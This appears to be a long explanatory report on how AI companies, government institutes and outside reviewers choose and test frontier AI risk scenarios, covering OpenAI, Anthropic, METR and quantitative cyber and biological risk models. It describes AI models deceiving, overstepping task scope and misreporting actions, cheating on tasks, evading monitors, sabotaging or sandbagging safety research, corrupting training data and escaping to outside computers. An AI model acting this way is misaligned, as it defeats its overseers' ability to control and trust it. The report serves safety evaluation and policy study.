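The European Union is more specific about which risks to assess. Its Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must assess all four even if its own criteria would exclude one. It must also look for other systemic risks and develop scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

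At OpenAI, the effect was clearest for loss of control. Under the Preparedness Framework, several abilities a model would need to escape human control, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, are only research categories. In its legal framework, OpenAI had to treat loss of control as a separate risk, and it defined three tiers. A first-tier model deceives only in narrow situations after heavy prompting. A second-tier model works at the level of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when overseers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading control.

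Except for the self-improvement tiers, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially, but evaluators now have something to test against. They still lack this for harmful manipulation, even though the law put that risk back on OpenAI's list too.

The duty to look for other risks seems to have had less effect. OpenAI describes a structured process for identifying systemic risks, which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics and governments. The process currently yields the same four categories that the Code names. This may be because no fifth risk deserves a place, but the low scores for finding unknown risks in Stelling and colleagues' study suggest that companies may instead stop searching once they have covered the compulsory list.

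### Institutes, outside testers and auditors

Government institutes can test risks that a company has left out. The UK AI Security Institute studies political persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tracks. Its study with Oxford researchers, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

The institute can also check a company's own findings. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. It turned off the models' safeguards for the test, which an ordinary customer could not do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute concluded that the result supported the Critical rating OpenAI had first given Astra in September.

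Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, the department gave the centre its present name and told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This standard is stricter than requiring an identifiable causal pathway, and it favours dangers that evaluators already know how to demonstrate. METR, which is independent of government, concentrates on measuring the length of software and research tasks that a model can complete alone. Its results are mainly relevant to automated research and loss of control.

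Governments have a particular advantage where the necessary knowledge is secret, as with nuclear weapons. But the same secrecy prevents officials from publishing their test questions, so the public has to trust the result.

Private testers such as SecureBio depend on the developer for access and time. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers often accept such a delay because early publication could help attackers. But a developer that names the areas also influences which scenarios outside assessors won't examine.

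Anthropic has more detailed rules for reviewers of its risk reports, some of which METR has already reviewed. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days.

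Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the trust requests one, or when a report covering a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research omits so much from its public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. A reviewer can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this check explicitly excludes whether the resulting decisions were sound.

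Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are acting under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might apply them. If the standards cover only procedures, an auditor could approve a company that carefully tests an incomplete list of scenarios.

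### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned whether it stayed within the scope it had been given, and the other concerned how it reported the actions it took during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because a user has little chance to step in when a model oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did.

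OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is clear evidence that misalignment tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the written criteria work. The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for deception and no score at which a deceptive model must stay unreleased. It comes closest in its safeguards against misaligned models, where OpenAI counts deception as evidence against a claim that a model has sound values. The company could cancel the release because its leadership has wide discretion, which might also have allowed it to go ahead.

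Comparing a model with its predecessor also creates a moving baseline. If the previous model set the bar, a more deceptive predecessor would have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra to pass. A fixed limit would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much deception is acceptable in a product that millions of people use.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A regulator making that decision would need to see the alignment results before release and have a standard to judge them by. SB 53 doesn't provide one, because it mainly holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves.

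OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing a model's alignment when the model enters internal use, before any customer has it. OpenAI published it the day after releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

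## From a feared outcome to a test

Evaluators turn a feared outcome into a task they can score by building a threat model, then designing a test around the step where the AI model's contribution matters most. They drop some scenarios at every stage, usually without recording which ones.

Evaluators drop some scenarios before the detailed work begins. Anthropic published its criteria for choosing threat models in its first company-wide risk report, in February 2026. It looks for harms that are both large and likely, and that AI would clearly add to, beyond what other technologies and existing conditions already create. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or not very damaging, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It gives higher priority to threats that would arrive with little warning and to threats whose study would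 help with others. Anthropic keeps the list short because it thinks careful work on a few risks leads to better safeguards than superficial work on many.

### A misuse example, step by step

Suppose an evaluator fears that criminals will use a model to shut down the computers of a large hospital group for several weeks, and that patients will die as a result. The choices in this invented case are typical.

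This evaluator started from an outcome, but another might start from a capability, by noticing that a new model is good at finding flaws in software and asking what someone could do with that skill. People who start from outcomes miss the harms they can't imagine, while those who start from capabilities tend to miss harms that need only ordinary skills, such as writing a convincing email, because nobody thinks of those skills as dangerous. Anthropic does both. It starts with the weapon in its weapons threat models, but in its threat model for automated research it starts with a capability and works out what would follow. With people in control, very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. The AI systems could also cause a catastrophe themselves if they had dangerous goals.

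The evaluator then chooses the actor. An intelligence service could probably attack the hospitals already, so a model would change little, and a teenager with no money would fail at several steps even with excellent advice. The evaluator settles on five criminals with some technical skill, a modest budget and six months. This choice is reasonable, but it excludes an intelligence service that uses a model to attack fifty hospital groups at once, where the model adds scale rather than skill. Anthropic limits this kind of omission in its weapons work by using two threat models. One covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who want a known weapon, and the other covers better-funded teams, perhaps with experts, who want a novel one.

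The evaluator then lists the steps the criminals have to take: choose a target, get into its network, reach the systems that matter, disable them, and keep them disabled while staff try to restore them. This list covers only one of several pathways. If the criminals could bribe an employee, they would skip some of these steps, and evaluators would learn nothing about that version of the attack by testing the model's skill at those steps.

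To find the bottleneck, the evaluator asks where the criminals are most likely to fail. Suppose their chances of success without the model are 90%, 50%, 10%, 80% and 50% at the five steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Their chance of completing the attack is the product of these, 1.8%. Perfect help with the first step would raise that only to 2%, but perfect help with the third would raise it to 18%, so the third step is the obvious one to test.

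A test of the bottleneck can easily miss modest help spread along the whole pathway, which may be what most users get from a general-purpose assistant. If a model improved each of the last four chances by a quarter, the total would rise to about 4.4%, more than double the original figure. But the chance on the third step would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, a difference few evaluators would notice in a test.

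At the bottleneck, the evaluator asks what the criminals could do without the model. If they could hire a specialist for the price of a subscription, the evaluator drops the scenario because the model adds nothing. The evaluator also drops it if the obstacle is something a model can't supply. Meta and OpenAI make this argument about the materials for a nuclear weapon.

Evaluators can't attack a real hospital, so the proxy task uses a simulated network. They can copy the software fairly well, but they have much more trouble simulating the technician who notices something odd overnight or the managers who decide whether to pay a ransom. As a result, evaluators tend to drop scenarios that depend on how people react at this stage, even when those reactions determine how much harm follows.

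Finally, the evaluator sets the passing score, or alert level. Ideally, this would be based on the pathway. If a 30% chance of success at the third step would make the whole attack too likely, the alert level should correspond to a chance below 30%, to leave room for better prompting and for the next model. But nobody knows which score on a simulated network corresponds to a 30% chance for five particular criminals, so evaluators often use another level, such as the average score of human experts. A comparison with experts is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure whether the criminals would succeed.

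### Whether the proxy tracks the pathway

A proxy can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. A model might fail the proxy and still help an attacker who takes another path, which is why Barnett and Thiergart wanted proxies to be necessary steps. Even a model that passes easily might not help anyone, if the main obstacle is something the proxy doesn't test. Biology tests are especially likely to overstate the danger, because most measure knowledge rather than laboratory skill.

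Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could consult AI models and one that had the internet without them. Both groups attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory, which stood in for part of a longer biological workflow. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of those tasks.

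Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

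So few people finished that the main measure could have detected only a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the completion rate with AI had passed 20%, more than three times the rate without it. The trial would probably have missed the effect of a model that doubled a novice's chances of finishing.

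The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers over a summer. Models of that period already did well on written tests, so an evaluator who had relied on those tests would probably have expected them to help novices more. Anyone whose threat model treats hands-on skill as the bottleneck therefore has a reason to give written tests less weight.

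The null result is much weaker evidence that the pathway is closed. Only one of many attackers needs to succeed, so a small rise in a low success rate can matter even if a trial can't measure it. Someone with a science degree, the actor in Anthropic's threat model, might benefit more than a novice because they can tell good advice from bad. The trial also covered laboratory work, so it can't settle how much a model helps with planning or choosing an approach. Models have changed since then too, and by September 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5.1 as able to give the kind of help described in its threshold for known weapons. A null result from the summer of 2025 can't count against that judgement, but it is a reason to repeat the trial with current models.

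### Explaining why a result means safety

Even a good proxy needs an argument that connects its score to a conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the published results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). Stein-Perlman found that the companies rarely explained why strong scores implied that a model was safe.

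OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI said the model fell short of the danger threshold without explaining why. Google gave multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance or stating what result would change its assessment. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to judge the size of the shortfall.

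The companies may have had good unpublished reasons. A biologist at OpenAI may well have judged, correctly, that o3's knowledge would not enable a novice to do the practical work, and the Hong trial somewhat supports that view. But a reader in 2025 could not check it.

Anthropic has since written out much more of the reasoning. For each of its four threat models, the February 2026 report describes the threat, the AI models' relevant abilities and the safeguards, and gives an overall assessment. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, also lists developments that would undermine its conclusion. One is a new model whose reasoning has improved by the equivalent of three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Another is any high-risk use of the model inside the company where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing. These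 developments serve as alert levels for the argument, and listing them in advance answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

But the evidence behind the argument is sometimes thin. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could do so within three months, even with better supporting tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had first answered that it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

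A clearer explanation doesn't make it easier to judge whether a model close to a threshold has crossed it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

### Misalignment, where there are few precedents

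Threat modelling for misuse relies heavily on past cases. People have broken into hospitals' computers and tried to make weapons, so evaluators know roughly who does these things and where they fail. There are few past cases of a model acting against its developer, so Anthropic's check against history helps little there, and several of the steps change.

When the actor is the model itself, its resources are whatever access people have given it. Asking what the model adds doesn't help evaluators rule out scenarios, because there would be no attack without the model. They also have to ask whether the model would try to attack, a question they can skip for a criminal whose motive they assume.

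The final harm is also harder to specify. Meta doubts that anyone can list the harms that would eventually follow a loss of control over a capable AI system, so for this risk it tests whether the controls fail. Evaluators then don't have to guess what an uncontrolled system would do, and one test can cover many possible outcomes. But they do have to know which controls matter, and a test of existing controls can falsely reassure them if a model could do serious harm while every control appeared to be working.

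Anthropic also stops short of the final harm, but it describes the steps leading to it in more detail. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) sets out nine pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a catastrophe. Each ends in an intermediate outcome, such as corrupted safety research, that would not directly cause mass deaths but would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of these outcomes or something similar, so it thought they were more productive to study than the catastrophes themselves. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who announced the report for Anthropic, described it as practice for obligations the company expected to face with more capable models.

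Instead of using a bottleneck, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single action would be. Frequent misbehaviour would probably require consistent dangerous goals, which a good audit has a fair chance of finding. A model that makes visible mistakes on long tasks would struggle with difficult actions. General evidence about the model's goals and abilities can therefore greatly reduce concern about pathways that need frequent or difficult misbehaviour, but it helps least with pathways where a few easy actions would be enough.

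| Pathway | How often the model would misbehave | Difficulty | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research | Often | Low | 2025 and 2026 |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rarely | High | 2025 and 2026 |
| Weaknesses planted in code to help later models | Rarely | High | 2025 and 2026 |
| Corrupted training data for later models | Sometimes | Moderate | 2025 and 2026 |
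| Leaks that damage the developer | Rarely | Low | 2025 only |
| Escape to outside computers and independent operation | Rarely | High | 2025 and 2026 |
| Lasting unauthorised operation inside the developer | Sometimes | High | 2025 and 2026 |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | Varies | Varies | 2025 and 2026 |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Often | Moderate | 2025 and 2026 |

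Proxy tasks for these pathways mostly measure whether a model is capable of sabotage. One of them, SHADE-Arena, requires a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4 did badly at this in 2025, although Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident in how well it had elicited the model's ability. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that a score above 60% by a later model would clearly be concerning. Anthropic later told METR that the SHADE-Arena experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The correction made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more suspicious of errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

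### How Anthropic chose its pathways

Most of the nine pathways concern work inside Anthropic. The company gives its models powerful access there before anyone else does, and a model could have large amounts of computing power within reach. Anthropic also thinks that concerns such as self-preservation would be most salient to a model there, and that sabotage there could most alter the course of AI development. It also included pathways at other large AI developers and major governments, which it believed accounted for most of the remaining risk.

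Anthropic's definition of sabotage excludes harms in which people's malicious intentions play a central part, because other threat models cover them. It also excludes milder faults, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. These are forms of misalignment, but Anthropic did not count them as pathways to catastrophe.

Anthropic also counted a model running without authorisation inside the company for less than a few days as targeted sabotage of safety research, and treated only longer episodes as a separate pathway. This keeps the list short while still covering brief episodes. But a model could damage more than safety research in two days, so an evaluator who took the category's name too literally might leave other kinds of damage untested.

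The largest area Anthropic set aside is use by ordinary customers. Customers can connect a model to almost any tool, and they may not tell the model or the company what those tools do. Anthropic said this made the risks harder to measure and manage, but that the difficulty was not a major factor in its decision to give them lower priority. It did so because it believed most of the danger lay inside AI developers and governments. That belief was easier to defend when models were weaker. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in 2026, it acknowledged that doing so created new pathways to harm.

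The list changed once, when Anthropic dropped the leaks pathway between the pilot report and February 2026. In 2025, Anthropic had called it the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from catastrophe. The connection to catastrophe was indirect because it assumed that Anthropic's success makes the world safer, so that damage to the company makes the world more dangerous. Someone who doubts that assumption would not have included the pathway.

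There was a reasonable case for dropping leaks from the list. But leaks were the only pathway on it that needed neither frequent nor difficult misbehaviour, and this is where Anthropic's general arguments were weakest. The remaining pathways fit those arguments better. A list aimed at catastrophe can reasonably leave out the most likely incident, so it is not a forecast of what will go wrong first.

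### Pathways that are not on the list

Anthropic has never claimed that its list is complete. In the section "Other Pathways", the pilot report acknowledged that misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe in many other ways and that nobody understood the possibilities deeply. It claimed only that its evidence gave grounds to consider any severe sabotage pathway, listed or not, largely mitigated.

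In February 2026, Anthropic kept the section's admission of ignorance but changed the claim. It now argued that its eight pathways, together with others that had similar risk factors and remedies, covered "the vast majority of relevant risk". This claim about how much of the danger the list represents is harder to support with tests of a model than the earlier claim about how well the safeguards worked.

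Much depends on what counts as "similar." If the same safeguards would work against an unlisted pathway, Anthropic can treat it as covered, which is sensible for many variations. For example, a model that sabotaged a security project instead of a safety experiment would face much the same checks. This leaves pathways that work differently, and a list drawn up this way gives little information about how common they are.

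Anthropic narrowed the scope more explicitly in its next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it in April, the company edited parts of it to clarify that those parts covered only failures like the ones already found in that model, rather than all future alignment risks.

### What METR made of the lists

METR reviewed both reports with access to passages that Anthropic had removed from the public versions. Each time, it agreed with Anthropic that low risk on every listed pathway would mean low sabotage risk overall, and that the risk was very low. Its main objections were to general claims about the models' goals and abilities, which Anthropic had used to argue that risk was low on most of the pathways.

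The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is over whether Opus 4 could reason about misaligned goals without writing any of that reasoning where monitors would see it. METR thought this possible in theory but unlikely. It also questioned how Anthropic decided which actions were difficult, especially targeted sabotage of safety research and corruption of training data. The difficulty of both depends on the precautions a company takes, and METR thought current models might already be capable of some sabotage if there were no precautions. Anthropic used difficulty to decide how far to trust its general evidence for each pathway, so a wrong rating would undermine its reassurance about that pathway.

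METR also thought that Anthropic paid too much attention to how a model carries out research tasks and too little to how it might steer a team towards the wrong questions. METR described this as a gap in two existing pathways and did not propose a tenth pathway.

METR's review changed the evidence as well as the argument. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The number of significant objections fell from six in METR's draft to three in its published review.

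In the 2026 review, METR had two main objections. It objected that Anthropic gave very little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, and relied mainly on the staff survey. It also objected to the alignment assessment, the tests and audits meant to show that the model had no dangerous goals. METR suspected that the model could recognise some of the staged situations as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

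The doubts about the alignment assessment weakened the case most on three pathways: widespread underperformance on safety research, corrupted training data, and sabotage of government decisions. For these three, Anthropic had named the model's lack of bad intentions as a strong safeguard. It had rated that safeguard only moderate for the other five, so the doubts mattered less there. METR still "mostly" agreed that the three pathways contributed little risk.

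METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a condition from the pilot report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. A rival with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage than Anthropic would. Without the condition, a change in another company's practices could invalidate part of the argument even if nothing changed at Anthropic.

Anthropic revised the report in March, and METR withdrew two of its significant objections. One had asked for testable claims about the abilities that sabotage would require, which would give evaluators something much closer to a real alert level. METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is useful evidence but isn't available before a release.

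While the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's work. It used its power of review only to have one minor point reworded. METR hopes to limit such powers to removing sensitive information in future.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic kept the eight pathways in its August 2026 report, which covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a detailed outside commentary, the company reworded some of them to say that a model "undermines" research or decisions, instead of saying that it sabotages them. The new word better fits harm that a model causes unintentionally, which Anthropic had already included in its definition of the threat.

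Anthropic made a larger change to the structure around the list, dividing the total risk from misalignment into three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through the eight pathways, misalignment that arises naturally but does harm in some other way, and misalignment that a person or an AI system has deliberately engineered. Each part now has its own argument, so what had been a short section at the end of a list is now a claim that reviewers can accept or reject.

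The outside commentary found the arguments for the two added parts unsatisfying. It summarized Anthropic's case on unlisted pathways as essentially that the company had tried its best to think of others. On deliberately engineered misalignment, Anthropic argued that few people would have a motive and that they would struggle to succeed undetected. Someone could at least investigate those claims about motive and detection. The argument about unlisted pathways depends on the imagination of the people who drew up the list, and a reviewer can test it only by trying to find a pathway they missed.

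Events outside the tests also affected the assessment. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident in its argument that severe misalignment was unlikely to arise without deliberate training. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited cybersecurity incidents as a reason. The number of pathways on its list did not change.

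## Putting a probability on a scenario

An evaluator can calculate a pathway's expected harm per year by multiplying three estimates: how often people will attempt it each year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this formula from older industries such as nuclear power. For misuse, they count attackers and attempts per attacker separately, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

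The chance of success is the product of the step chances, as in the hospital example. For a pathway with three steps:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group wants to cut off a city's water by attacking the computers that control the pumps. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Chance without the AI model | Chance with it |
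|---|---|---|
| Break into the water company's office network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Get from there into the control system | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Write commands that stop the pumps | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Go unnoticed until the commands run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the pumps off while staff try to restart them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The model helps with only two of the five steps, but the chance of completing the attack rises tenfold.

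Both totals look small because they describe a single attempt. If criminals make 40 attempts a year, they can expect one success every ten years without the model and one a year with it. The chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 10% to 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. If each success costs $30 million, the expected harm rises from $3 million to $30 million a year. It would reach $60 million if the model also doubled the number of attempts.

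### Shared causes, other routes and uncertain inputs

The answer changes if two steps depend on the same thing. Suppose half of all water companies have night staff who always notice the attack and restart the pumps, and the other half have nobody on duty. An evaluator who considers the last two steps, going unnoticed and keeping the pumps off, separately will give each a chance of 0.5, or 0.25 for the pair. But attackers go unnoticed only at companies with no night staff, where they can always keep the pumps off. The true chance for the pair is therefore 0.5, and the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time without the model, twice the original estimate.

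Suppose the evaluator overlooked that a group that fails can still bribe an engineer, which works 1% of the time with or without AI. Including bribery raises the group's overall chance of success to about 1.2% without the model and 3.5% with it. The evaluator therefore underestimated the total danger but overestimated the model's relative effect, which is less than threefold once bribery is included.

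Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If the true chance at every step could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the overall chance, estimated at 0.25%, could be anywhere from 0.008% to 8%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but someone who overrates one of a company's defences may well overrate the others.

Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. If the evaluator has guessed ten times too many attempts, the estimates of yearly harm with and without the model are both ten times too high, but the ratio between them is still ten. The evaluator can therefore use that ratio, or the steps the model improves most, to help choose between tests even when the total is unreliable.

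### Structured expert elicitation

For most AI scenarios, there are no records from which to calculate these inputs, so researchers ask specialists to estimate them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants. The usual procedure developed from the Delphi method of the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

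In SaferAI's version, experts first make their estimates alone, so that they can't simply follow a senior colleague. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates, and the organisers pool the results. For each input, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. A computer then draws a value for every input from these ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to show how uncertain the result is.

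To give the experts something concrete to judge, SaferAI shows them a task from a published test and asks them to imagine that it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks produces estimates for models that do not exist yet.

The organisers also have to decide how finely to divide the pathway. Murray and colleagues found advantages in both narrow and broad questions. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where a model helps most. But each division requires the organisers to specify how the attack proceeds, and they will miss some of the ways it could happen. A person who is asked only whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a network can allow for methods the organisers never listed.

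### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of attack. They chose the attacks by combining types of attacker, target and method, then favouring those that had been common. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and any in which they expected AI to make little difference. They therefore judged plausibility before estimating any probabilities. They acknowledge that a completely new kind of attack would need a different approach.

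For each scenario, they used incident data and case studies to estimate the risk without AI, and a specialist reviewed the figures. To test this kind of review, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The scenario required about 50 estimates, each with a justification. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

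In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human panel's on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the added risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Checking only the step probabilities would have missed most of this disagreement.

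In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation for these two decreases was partly that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But Claude's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed rare, expensive attacks from the average. Part of the apparent reduction in risk therefore came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

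Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to a model's abilities, and they did not model how defenders would respond. Their idea of the best available AI was also soon out of date. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

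### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never happened.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of expert views on how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, affect biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

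Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio to check, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The experts were wrong by at least five years about when the ability would arrive, though they may have been right about what it would mean. A developer that relied on their timing would have prepared its tests and safeguards too late.

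Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk had now risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median was still 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Some forecasters may also have lowered their estimates because of safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert thought that protections on AI models and screening of DNA orders could together reduce a risk of 1.25% to 0.4%. Still, the two surveys are a reason to doubt that people's answers to "what if" questions predict what they will believe when the condition comes true.

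The later survey also asked people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where the completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. The median forecasts were 27% and 12%. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. Across the two studies, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help people do that work.

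Their estimates of the risk itself varied widely. A quarter of the 77 put the yearly chance of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Those who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, not far from the overall figure, so their success gives little guidance on which estimate to trust. After learning the results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

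Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled a single pathway in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the effect of practical obstacles, such as being caught
- the share who would try in a given year
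- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

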